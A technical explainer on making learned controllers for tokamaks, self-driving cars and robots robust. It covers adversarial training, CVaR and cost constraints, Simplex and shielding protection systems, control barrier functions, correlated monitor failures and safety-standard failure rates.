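Pinto and colleagues reasoned that many modelling errors act like extra forces. Higher friction, for example, resembles a push against the direction of motion. A controller that withstands every push should cope with changes in friction, even if nobody varied friction during training. They also expected the adversary to find hard cases more efficiently than random sampling would.

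One study trained 50 policies per task. On the four harder tasks, adversarial training gave a higher average reward than ordinary training even when nothing disturbed the robot in testing. Robust training therefore doesn't always reduce performance under normal conditions.

The result depends on the adversary's strength. An adversary with no strength reduces the method to ordinary reinforcement learning, while one that is too strong makes the controller fail every time, leaving it nothing to learn from. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites work showing that training can become unstable even on simple linear plants like those in the examples above.

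Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, tried to prevent this by rewarding the adversary for the damage it does relative to the square of the force it uses. Pushing harder then raises its reward only if the damage grows proportionally faster than the squared force. On a simulated double pendulum, their controller performed best of the methods compared at every force tested, including one stronger than the adversary could use in training. The advantage was smaller on a single pendulum, which is easier to balance.

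Adversarial training can miss weaknesses that the adversary doesn't find, so a policy that resists one adversary may still lose to another, as happened with the repaired Go programs.

### Conditional value at risk

The methods so far deal mainly with doubt about the plant. A risk-sensitive objective also takes account of bad luck in a plant that the designers know perfectly. The most common one is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of returns. For returns $R$ that vary continuously, it is

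$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid R \le Q_\alpha(R)\right],$$

where $Q_\alpha(R)$ is the return that a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes fall below.

An algorithm called EPOpt runs episodes on a collection of simulated plants with different masses, frictions and other properties, then trains the controller on the episodes where it performs worst. EPOpt also adjusts the collection to match measurements from the real plant as they arrive.

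In the example, CVaR chooses caution even if everyone knows that $p$ is exactly 0.02. Out of 100 fast actions, the worst five contain two failures and three successes on average, so with $\alpha = 0.05$ the fast action scores

$$\frac{2\times(-100)+3\times 10}{5} = -34,$$

against 7 for the cautious one. This protects against moderately rare failures that an average would hide.

Very rare failures can still have too little effect on CVaR to change which action is chosen. If the fast action fails once in 10,000 episodes, the average of its worst 5 percent is 9.78, and maximizing CVaR still selects the fast action. Averaging only the worst 0.3 percent would make the cautious action score higher. But then only 3 of every 1,000 episodes would contribute to learning, and the failure would still have to occur among them.

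### Constraints on cost

Constrained reinforcement learning separates performance from harm. The policy earns rewards $r_t$ as usual, but each step also has a cost $c_t$, such as the time a coil spends near its limit. Training maximises the expected reward on condition that the expected total cost stays within a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right]\le d.$$

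The usual way to solve this is to turn the constraint into an adjustable penalty. With $R$ and $C$ as the total reward and cost of an episode, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[C]-d\right),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

The algorithm alternates between improving the policy under the current penalty $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$, which rises when the average cost is above the budget and falls when it is below. Designers then only need to choose an acceptable amount of harm, and training finds a penalty that enforces it. This avoids some of the guesswork behind the driving rewards under which a crash scored higher than staying parked.

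A constraint on expected cost still permits rare violations. Suppose each failure in the example has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01 per episode. With $p = 0.02$ and a penalty of $\lambda$ per failure, the fast action is worth $7.8 - 0.02\lambda$ and the cautious one is worth 7, so they are equal at $\lambda = 40$. The best policy under the constraint takes each action half the time. On average, it earns 7.4 per episode and fails once in 100 episodes, which meets the constraint exactly, but each failure still loses 100 in reward.

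The budget also does not constrain how harm is distributed across episodes. A policy that slightly exceeds a limit in every episode can have the same expected cost as one that melts the reactor wall once a year. Designers can limit severe violations by applying the budget to the CVaR of the cost, but to prevent violations at every step they need another mechanism, such as a filter that blocks unsafe commands.

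Chen and colleagues show why harm must be measured separately from task performance. They trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer without exceeding a budget for joint strain. A policy trained with domain randomisation scored 99.6 percent on the task but exceeded the budget in every episode. SPiDR, a method that adds a penalty where its models of the system make different predictions about safety, got the same task score and exceeded the budget in only 16 percent of episodes.

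### What caution costs

Making a controller more robust reduces its performance most when the machine has to work near its limits. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) trained a scaled-down race car with different amounts of randomisation. With more variation in tyre friction, the car left the track less but took longer per lap. When the researchers randomised all the car's properties, including its mass and weight distribution, it was slower and strayed further off the track than when they randomised only friction.

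On ordinary roads, worst-case planning leads to hesitant driving. A car that must be able to stop for anyone who might step out 5 metres ahead can't drive faster than about 12 miles an hour, assuming a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and hard braking on a dry road. That speed may be appropriate beside a school at drop-off time, but a car that drove so slowly past every pedestrian would obstruct traffic and might provoke the aggressive driving mentioned earlier.

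In a tokamak, caution usually means a weaker plasma. When JET raised its plasma current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes in 2020, the share of pulses that disrupted rose from about 20 to about 50 percent, according to *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025). A policy that weighted disruptions heavily enough would stay at the lower current. But keeping the plasma's pressure 10 percent lower would reduce a power plant's fusion power by about 19 percent.

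If the uncertainty set is too wide, a policy can perform poorly in every plant. Suppose the cautious action normally gives a reward of 7, but designers are so unsure of the plant that they allow for a 0.07 probability that it gives −100 instead. Its worst-case average reward is then about −0.5. If doing nothing gives a reward of 0, the robust policy does nothing, even in plants where the cautious action would have worked well.

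Sometimes no fixed policy works for every plant in the set. In the loop with the growing error, the product $kg$ must lie between 0.2 and 2.2 for stability. If the largest possible gain $g$ is more than 11 times the smallest, no single correction $k$ stabilises every plant.

Training for robustness doesn't always reduce performance, though. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports similar performance in simulation with and without domain randomisation, and the policies trained with it were slightly faster on average. Cha and colleagues likewise found that their robust training method improved walking under normal conditions. Instead of varying the simulator's parameters, they added joint forces generated by a small neural network with new random weights in each episode. The robot averaged 0.83 metres per second, about twice the speed achieved with domain randomisation.

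### Reducing the uncertainty

Engineers can avoid some of this loss by learning more about the plant. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends first measuring the important properties as accurately as practical and then randomising what remains uncertain. In the example, evidence that $p$ can't exceed 0.025 would show that the fast action is safe enough on average, and the robust policy would recover most of the lost reward.

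The race car's average lap took 5.8 seconds when Czechmanowski and colleagues included the delayed response of the motor and steering in the simulator, and 6.8 seconds when they left it out. They conclude that randomisation can't fully compensate for an inaccurate model.

However, narrowing the uncertainty about rare failures takes many trials. If the true value of $p$ is 0.02, showing with 95 percent confidence that it is low enough for the fast action takes about 1,500 trials, of which about 30 would fail. A robot may survive 30 failures, but a power plant can't tolerate 30 severe disruptions to find out how often they happen.

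A controller can also learn about the plant while operating it. Grand-Clément describes a controller that repeatedly chooses between two actions but isn't told which one leads to a reward and which to nothing. The best robust policy without memory chooses at random every time, while a policy with memory can choose at random once and then repeat or switch depending on the result. At a discount factor of 0.9, memory raises the guaranteed return from about 2.4 to 4.3. The race car's policy had no memory, so it couldn't estimate how slippery the track was and had to drive cautiously on all of it.

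Engineers have used adaptive controllers since the 1950s, when they designed autopilots that adjusted to changes in altitude and speed. The commands from such a controller must both control the system and reveal how it responds. But Matni and colleagues note that researchers have identified conditions under which adaptive controllers become unstable.

Adaptation works well in Grand-Clément's example because a wrong first guess loses only one reward. A plasma controller may have only a few milliseconds to detect that its coils are weaker than expected, and if a car first detects ice when braking for a pedestrian, it is too late to adapt. Adaptation is more promising for slow changes, such as ageing sensors or worn brake pads. Even then, the controller must be robust enough to keep operating safely until it has adapted.

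### Does robustness to one disturbance carry over to others?

Chen and colleagues ran the broadest of the recent comparisons. They tested 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms on walking, object handling, navigation and vehicle control, under 220 different disturbance settings. They froze each policy after training. The robust methods led the standard ones by 10.3 points on a normalised score under the mildest quarter of disturbances, but by only 5.1 under the strongest quarter, where both groups scored much lower.

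The disturbance a method was designed for didn't reliably predict where it did best. ATLA-SA, which trains the policy against an adversary that falsifies its observations, also did best among methods that learn by interaction when the disturbance affected the policy's actions. A version of domain randomisation designed for changes in the plant's physics also led when commands took effect late.

Other studies show how unevenly robustness carries over:

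| Training | Untrained disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary that pushes a double pendulum (Lee and Lee) | Changed masses | Lowest cost of the methods compared in 8 of 9 cases |
| Randomised robot properties (Cha and colleagues) | Springy joints | Speed fell from 0.42 to 0 m/s |
| Random joint forces (Cha and colleagues) | Springy joints | Speed fell from 0.83 to 0.36 m/s |

Robustness to one disturbance seems most likely to carry over to another when both affect the controlled system in a similar way. For example, a push and a change in mass both alter how a pendulum accelerates. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that adversarial training can help a controller handle changes in friction or mass. Cha and colleagues' random forces resemble the effect of springy joints more closely than randomised masses do, which may explain why that robot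 kept walking.

Even a method designed to handle changed dynamics can lose much of its performance. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) tested such a method on a simulated running robot. A mild change in the robot's body shape reduced the method's performance by 42.1 percent, compared with 62.4 and 78.9 percent for two competing methods.

Combined disturbances are even harder to handle. Chen and colleagues exposed their strongest online and offline methods to several disturbances at once, and both fell below half their normal scores. On a real road, rain can reduce grip, blur the camera and hide lane markings at the same time.

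The apparent size of a disturbance is also a poor guide to its effect. In a test of a robot controlled from camera images, blur changed the images by only 13 percent but reduced performance to a third of normal. Changing the brightness altered the images about seven times as much but barely reduced performance.

These comparisons depend on what the testers chose to vary. *Robust Gymnasium* warns that different disturbance settings can significantly change how algorithms compare. In Glossop's cart-and-pole test, where the robust methods had no clear advantage, adding random noise during training mostly didn't help either. A developer can't rely on a general ranking to choose a method for a plasma or a car, and has to test methods on the system being controlled, with disturbances likely to occur there.

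### Changes that nobody included

All these methods require someone to describe what can go wrong. Domain randomisation needs a list of parameters and their ranges, and a robust Markov decision process needs an uncertainty set. CVaR can weight only the bad outcomes that the simulator produces, and a cost constraint covers only the harms that designers measure.

Pinto and colleagues hoped to avoid this problem because they considered it infeasible to list every parameter that might differ. Their adversary works without such a list, but its designers still decide where it can push and how hard. Cha and colleagues' random forces also cover more kinds of error because they don't depend on a list, but they have a similar limit. A controller trained to withstand unexpected forces may still fail when a sensor reports the wrong position.

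Designers can add a variation to training once they know about it, as the DIII-D researchers did with lasting heat. But if SPARC's designers had overlooked the effect of the metal supports and randomised the coils' strength by 20 percent, the policy would never have trained with coils at half strength, and its training score would not have revealed the problem.

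## Can a separate protection system make up for an unreliable controller?

A protection system can make up for many of a learned controller's failures, but only if it detects them in time and its fallback can handle them. If a controller fails once in 1,000 hours and a monitor catches 99 percent of the failures, the two together fail once in 100,000 hours, provided the monitor's misses are independent of the controller's failures. A shared sensor, a wrong model or an emergency in which stopping is dangerous can remove much of that benefit.

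### The case for not trusting the learned part

Nobody can yet prove that a large neural network will control a plasma or a car well in every situation, and random testing finds rare failures slowly. Designers may not need such a proof if a simpler controller can always keep the system safe and something hands control to it in time. The network's mistakes would then reduce performance without causing harm. Engineers would have to verify only the simple parts, and developers could retrain the network without repeating that work. On this view, high robustness in the learned controller is useful but not necessary for safety.

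People already build safe systems around parts they can't verify. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Engineers can't verify the patient's behavior, so the system has to be safe whatever the patient does.

### The Simplex architecture

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, a general way to make up for an unreliable controller. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

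Sha's simplest example is sorting a list. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They allow the fast program to rearrange the items but not to add, delete or change any, and then quickly check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct.

A control command is harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether it is the right one. Simplex therefore checks only whether the plant would remain recoverable:

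1. Engineers calculate the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller can bring the plant back.
2. At each step, the learned controller proposes a command.
3. A runtime monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
4. If that state lies inside the recoverable region, the plant receives the command, even if it is a poor one.
5. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

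A monitor can count a plant as safe when it is very close to the point where it can't recover. In the earlier example, the plant's error grows by 20 percent per step. If the strongest possible correction removes 1 unit of error per step, it only matches the growth at an error of 5, so the recoverable region is every error below 5. If the error is 4 and the learned controller does nothing, the error rises to 4.8, which the monitor allows. Doing nothing again would raise it to 5.76, so the simple controller takes over and corrects at full strength. The error then falls to 4.76, 4.71 and so on, and takes 17 steps to drop below 1.

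The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement. Its normal flight software is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. A secondary controller uses the control laws of the older Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise. This protects the aircraft but prevents the normal controller from operating in states that only it can handle. In a tokamak, the most productive plasmas may be ones that a simpler controller cannot stabilise.

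The gain in reliability comes from a simple and reliable core, not just from having two different controllers. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 article, Foo notes that dividing development effort among different versions can raise or lower reliability. Sha requires that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the core, that the core runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the faults that designers have assumed.

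Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, apply the idea to autonomous systems that run on neural networks, because they do not yet consider such networks trustworthy.

### Shielding

Simplex replaces one controller with another, whereas a shield corrects individual actions and can do so during training as well as in use. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from safety rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. Designers also supply a rough model of how the plant can respond to each action.

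An algorithm then treats control as a game. The plant can make any move that the model allows, the controller responds, and the controller loses if the system ever breaks a rule. Solving the game gives the set of states from which the controller can always avoid losing. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to a state in that set.

One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank. Up to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. Opening it can therefore add up to 6 litres before the controller may close it again, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. A rule based only on the current level might allow the valve to open at 98 litres, and the tank could overflow.

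The shield can act before the policy, by giving it a list of safe actions, or after the policy, by replacing an unsafe choice. The second arrangement also works with a frozen policy. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on a simulated car that learned to drive around a block without hitting the walls. Computing the shield took 2 seconds. The shielded car never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. This was an easy case because the walls didn't move and the shield received the car's exact position.

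### Control barrier functions

Plasmas and cars move continuously, so engineers often use a continuous version of the same idea. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a safety margin $h(x)$ that is positive when the state $x$ is safe and zero at the edge of safety. A command $u$ is acceptable if

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. (The general theory allows other increasing functions of $h$ on the right.) The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. At zero it may not shrink at all, so a plant that starts out safe stays safe.

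For a car at speed $v$ and distance $d$ from a stationary obstacle, with a maximum braking deceleration of $a$, a suitable margin is the distance left over after full braking:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

If $u$ is the car's acceleration, with braking negative, then $\dot d = -v$ and $\dot v = u$. The margin changes at the rate $\dot h = -v - vu/a$, and the barrier inequality becomes

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

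At 30 miles an hour, with hard braking of 7 metres per second squared and $\alpha$ set to 1 per second, the limits are:

| Distance to obstacle | Margin $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 27.2 m | 7.2 m/s², more than most cars can reach |
| 26.2 m | 13.4 m | 0 |
| 20 m | 7.2 m | −3.3 m/s² |
| 12.8 m | 0 | −7 m/s², full braking |

A filter between the policy and the brakes applies the permitted command closest to the policy's command. At 20 metres, if the policy commands coasting, the filter brakes at 3.3 metres per second squared. If the policy is already braking at 5 metres per second squared, the filter changes nothing.

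The fallback in this margin is full braking. In the general method Ames and colleagues give, the designer chooses an emergency manoeuvre, works out where it leads from each state, and sets $h$ to the smallest clearance along the way. The calculation takes one line for a car on a straight road, but it becomes much harder as the number of state variables grows, which is a problem for plasmas.

### A barrier function on a real lorry

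In *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) put such a filter on a full-size lorry without a trailer. The lorry had to keep a safe distance behind a vehicle that braked hard from about 36 miles an hour. The researchers fed the lorry's controller a recording of the lead vehicle's motion to make the runs comparable.

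The filter kept the required distance in simulation but consistently failed to do so on the road, because the lorry's deceleration lagged behind the commands. At times the actual and commanded values differed by about 4 metres per second squared. The researchers then redesigned the filter to allow for errors of up to 4.5 metres per second squared, and with well-chosen settings the lorry kept its distance in all three runs.

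The lorry's stopping distance depended heavily on the settings. It stopped about 25 metres behind the lead vehicle with one setting and about 6 metres behind with another. The mathematical guarantee was much weaker than the measured result. For the more cautious setting, the guarantee allowed the lorry to come 40 metres closer than the safe distance, but in the tests the lorry always had at least 22 metres to spare. The evidence that this filter was safe therefore came mainly from a few road tests, which protection systems were supposed to make less necessary.

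### Protection on tokamaks

Researchers at DIII-D run their learned models inside a common framework called PACMAN. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga et al., 2025) describes how PACMAN handles errors. PACMAN first checks the measurements, for example whether a temperature is above zero, whether the data are recent, and whether the plasma shape calculation has converged. If an essential measurement is missing, the model that needs it doesn't run, and the controller that depends on that model issues no command. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same equipment, PACMAN sends neither and alerts the operators. Finally, it keeps every command within fixed limits on heating power, gas valve voltage and coil current.

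One controller in this framework was a reinforcement learning policy that set the heating power to control the plasma's pressure and insulation. The checks protect the machine from missing data and extreme commands, but they would not catch the biased energy sensor in the ITER-scale simulation described earlier. Its readings were recent, positive and plausible, and the policy's response to them might not exceed any limit.

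PACMAN typically completes a cycle in about 20 milliseconds, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026). Rothstein and colleagues consider it unsuitable for vertical displacement events, which can develop in less than a millisecond. They point out that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad command, and suggest that later versions could safely shut down the plasma instead of doing nothing.

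TCV's control system already has more than one level of response. *Integrated real-time supervisory management for off-normal-event handling and feedback control* (2020) describes a supervisor that calculates how close the plasma is to a known disruption limit and chooses a set of control tasks. One set is for normal operation, a backup set tries to stabilise the plasma, and a third softens a disruption if the first two fail to prevent it. In one experiment, the researchers added gas to push the plasma towards its density limit, and the supervisor changed tasks as the plasma got closer to the limit.

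ITER assigns protection to separate systems. *Configurable real-time emergency pulse termination system for investment protection* (García Siguero, 2026) describes three layers. The plasma control system runs the machine under normal conditions, the interlock system protects the machine from failures, and the central safety system protects people and guards against nuclear hazards. ITER states that the interlock and safety systems act fully independently of the ordinary control system. According to slides published by CERN (2016), the interlocks are meant to ensure that no failure of ordinary control can seriously damage the machine or put it out of service.

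ITER's interlocks can end a pulse but can't make every ending harmless, so an unreliable plasma controller could still endanger the machine. According to the *Report of the US ITER Research Program Research Needs Workshop* (2023), occasional disruptions are expected whatever operators do, and mitigation is the last line of defence. The report warns that ITER may have to limit its plasma current, and so its performance, if operators can't rely on mitigation.

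### Inspecting the plan before using it

Reinforcement learning can also work entirely in advance, so people see the result before it reaches the machine. *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* used it to plan ramp-downs, the phase at the end of a pulse when operators reduce the plasma's current and energy. The policy's only input was time, so its output was a fixed schedule for the plasma's current, heating power and shape. The researchers programmed each schedule into TCV's control system by hand.

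The researchers trained the policy in a simulator that combined physics equations with neural networks. The simulator was trained on data from 311 earlier pulses, only five of them near the experiment's high-performance conditions. During the policy's training, they varied the starting state, the heat losses and other uncertain quantities, and penalised schedules that had more than a 5 percent chance of crossing a stability limit.

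The team ran nine pulses and spent two of them fixing an old software fault. The other seven ended with less current (p = 0.024) and less stored energy (p = 0.0025) than the five earlier high-performance pulses, and both reductions make a disruption at the end less harmful. With the two debugging pulses included, the difference in current was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The researchers advise caution because the sample is small and the machine's condition changes over time.

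On the last day, all four pulses ended below the target current of 40 kiloamperes. Two of them started at 170 kiloamperes, 20 percent more than the others, and the researchers had no ramp-down data for high-performance plasmas at that current. One of these two ended safely even though it also lost some of its heating and developed a tearing mode, neither of which the simulator had included.

Before one earlier pulse, people could read the whole schedule but couldn't see from it how sensitive the plasma would be. The schedule looked acceptable because the vertical instability would grow at a tolerable rate if the plasma followed the plan exactly. But the gap between the plasma and the inner wall differed slightly from the plan, the growth rate rose about tenfold, and the pulse ended in a vertical displacement event. The schedule had to be robust too, so the researchers added errors in this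 gap to the training, and a later plasma with similar errors stayed stable.

### What the monitor has to know

All these methods rely on a model of the plant. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of shielding and consider it unavoidable. In their game, the shield wins if the plant does something the model rules out, so the proof of safety doesn't cover that case. Yet unmodelled behaviour is also a common reason learned controllers fail.

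A monitor that relies on an incorrect model can fail to detect a problem until it is too late. If a fault halves the strength of the actuator in the earlier example, the largest recoverable error falls from 5 to 2.5, but a monitor with the old model still lets the error approach 5. Similarly, suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car at 30 miles an hour. A braking filter set for a dry road calculates that the car can stop with 2 metres to spare. If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 22 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 17 miles an hour.

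Designers can avoid the second problem by assuming wet-road braking all year, at the usual price of a slower car on dry roads.

### Acting before recovery becomes impossible

Many designs for backup controllers guarantee that the plant will eventually return to safety, but not by when, as *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out. For an unstable plasma the deadline is short. If the vertical error grows at rate $\gamma$, and the monitor needs a time $\tau$ to detect a failure and switch controllers, it has to act while the error is still below

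$$z_{\text{switch}} = z_{\max}\,e^{-\gamma\tau},$$

where $z_{\max}$ is the largest error from which the fallback can recover. This assumes that the learned controller does nothing during the delay. If it pushes the plasma the wrong way, the threshold has to be lower still.

With a delay of 2 milliseconds and SPARC's planned growth rate of 91 per second, the monitor does not have to act until the error reaches 83 percent of the recoverable limit. At a growth rate of 500 per second, it has to act at 37 percent. If the limit is 6 percent of the plasma's minor radius, these thresholds are 5 and 2.2 percent of the radius. SPARC's designers expect ordinary disturbances of up to 3 percent, so a monitor with the lower threshold would take control away from a learned controller that was working normally.

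A faster monitor would allow a higher threshold. A learned controller that keeps disturbances small would too, because the monitor could then treat a moderate error as a sign of failure. In this respect, the protection system works better when the controller is good.

### When the fallback causes harm

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her, and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

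Pulling over after a collision is a sensible fallback in most cases, since a car standing in traffic can cause another crash. Here the software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over and made the injury worse. Making an emergency stop and waiting for help would have been safer, but a rule to do so after every collision would leave cars in fast traffic or on railway crossings. Because no single fallback is right everywhere, choosing one depends partly on correctly interpreting the scene, which the software may have just failed to do.

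A fallback that relies on people can also run out of capacity when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across a large part of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, so the driving software often handled them. According to the company, the cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and so many requests arrived at once that replies came late.

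Remote assistants can be overwhelmed when many self-driving cars ask for help at once. For example, if 800 cars each ask for help once in eight hours and each request takes a minute, the company needs fewer than two assistants on average. If a blackout makes every car ask once in ten minutes, it needs 80. A company that staffs for ordinary days will then have long queues, and each waiting car may block an ambulance. Even a prompt answer may be wrong, as in Austin, where a remote assistant told a car that it could pass a school bus.

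When a tokamak's controller fails, the obvious fallback is to end the pulse, which is itself risky. In JET's recent high-performance campaign, most disruptions happened while operators were ending pulses, according to a study cited in the TCV ramp-down paper. Ramping down a healthy plasma is already difficult, and an emergency ramp-down starts from a plasma that the learned controller has failed to control. It may also have to rely on the same broken sensor or weakened coil that caused the failure.

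### When one event defeats both systems

A protection system seems most effective when its failures are independent of the controller's. If the learned controller fails $\lambda$ times an hour, the monitor misses a fraction $m$ of those failures, and the fallback always works, then the combined system fails $\lambda m$ times an hour. For example, if the controller fails once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one failure in 100, the combined system fails once in 100,000 hours.

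Now suppose that a fraction $\beta$ of the controller's failures come from events that also blind the monitor. The combined rate is

$$\lambda\left[\beta + (1-\beta)\,m\right].$$

With $\beta$ at 5 percent, this is $0.001 \times (0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.01)$, or about 6 failures in 100,000 hours. The rate is six times higher than before, although 95 percent of the controller's failures still leave the monitor working normally. The effects of various improvements are:

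| Controller failures | Share that blind the monitor | Monitor misses otherwise | Combined failures per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 0 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 5% | 1 in 100 | 6.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 5.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 1% | 1 in 100 | 2.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 5% | 1 in 100 | 0.6 |

Making the monitor ten times better at detecting ordinary failures reduces the total by only about 14 percent. A monitor that never missed an ordinary failure would still leave 5 failures in 100,000 hours. Removing shared causes of failure reduces the total more, and making the controller more reliable reduces it in proportion to the drop in the controller's failure rate.

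Many events can affect both the policy and the monitor. Heavy rain can hide a pedestrian from the camera they share. A faulty power supply can disable a group of magnetic sensors. If developers tune the policy and the monitor on the same simulator, an error in the simulator affects both. Separate sensors and computers, like those of ITER's independent layers, protect against some of these causes, but not against the weather or a physical effect that nobody has modelled.

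$\beta$ is also hard to measure, and assuming it is zero is the most optimistic choice. A developer can estimate $m$ by deliberately causing known failures and counting how many the monitor misses. But $\beta$ depends on failures that nobody thought of, and a controller that rarely fails provides few examples.

### How much robustness the controller still needs

A monitor allows a learned controller to fail more often than the whole system may, but how much more often depends on how many failures affect both the controller and the monitor. For example, if 5 percent of controller failures also disable the monitor, and the monitor misses 1 percent of the rest, the controller may fail no more than once in about 6,000 hours to keep the combined rate to one failure in 100,000 hours. A designer who assumed the monitor failed independently would accept one controller failure in 1,000 hours, and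 the system would fail about six times as often as the target allows.

How robust the controller must be also depends on the conditions. It can be fragile when the monitor has good data, errors grow slowly and the fallback works, as when a car loses its lane markings on an empty street in daylight. In fog or after a sensor fails, the monitor may be of little use, and the controller has to operate safely without its help. Developers should test the controller in conditions that weaken the protection, and also with the protection switched off. Otherwise, a successful test may only show that the monitor worked.

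Training with a shield can make the controller itself less reliable. If the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one and the policy still collects the reward, the policy has no reason to avoid unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this because their shield stays active after training, but a policy that depends on its shield is dangerous whenever the shield is wrong. They also describe a version that penalises the policy for each unsafe choice, which teaches it to avoid such choices but doesn't guarantee that it will. In one of their tests, the policies trained with penalties found a longer route than the best policy trained without them.

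Finally, the controller may not call for the fallback too often. Let $n$ be the number of handovers per hour, including false alarms, and let a fraction $q$ of them go wrong. The total failure rate is then approximately

$$\lambda\left[\beta + (1-\beta)\,m\right] + nq.$$

If the controller fails once in 10,000 hours and the other values stay as above, the first term uses up 0.6 of the one failure allowed in 100,000 hours. If one handover in 100 goes wrong, the remaining 0.4 allows one handover in about 2,500 hours. Roughly a quarter of these handovers would respond to real failures, so false alarms could happen no more than about once in 3,200 hours. If only one handover in 10,000 went wrong, as might be true of a car that can always stop in a quiet street, the limit would allow about one handover a day.

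A power plant may need a stricter limit for economic reasons. One handover every 2,500 hours is 3.5 a year. If each one shuts down the plant, that is more than ten times the 0.3 unplanned outages a year that Takeda calculated for a competitive fusion plant. To stay within that figure, the controller and its monitor together could trigger a shutdown only about once every 29,000 hours of operation, even if every shutdown was safe.

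## What failure rates do safety standards demand, and can they be demonstrated?

The strictest class in IEC 61508, the main industrial safety standard, allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Confirming that rate by testing alone would take about 34,000 years of operation without a failure. Rules for self-driving cars mostly set no such number and instead require manufacturers to argue from several kinds of evidence that their cars are safe enough.

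### The four classes of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. Engineers decide how much each function has to reduce a risk and give it one of four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, publishes the limits for each level:

| Level | Functions needed at most once a year | Functions needed more often or all the time |
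|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Fewer than 1 failure in 10 demands | Fewer than 1 dangerous failure in 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | Fewer than 1 in 100 | Fewer than 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Fewer than 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | Fewer than 1 in 100 million hours |

A rate of one severe disruption every ten years, or about 88,000 hours, is slightly too high for SIL 1. American drivers cause roughly one death per 3.3 million hours of driving, which falls in the range of SIL 2. The comparison is loose because the standard counts dangerous failures of a single function, most of which kill nobody. A driving system that failed dangerously once in a million hours would match the human death rate if about three in ten of those failures were fatal.

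Engineers can calculate such rates for hardware, which wears out at random. Software doesn't wear out, so IEC 61508 recommends stricter development methods at higher levels. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found it astonishing that users of the standard still couldn't agree on what following these methods proves about a system's reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at SIL 4, even though another part of the standard calls it very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

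### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 for cars. It grades each hazard from A to D by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver could prevent that harm. At level D, the strictest, the rate at which random hardware faults violate a safety goal must be below one per 100 million hours. The standard sets no equivalent limit for software. In a driverless car, nobody can step in to prevent harm, so more hazards get higher grades.

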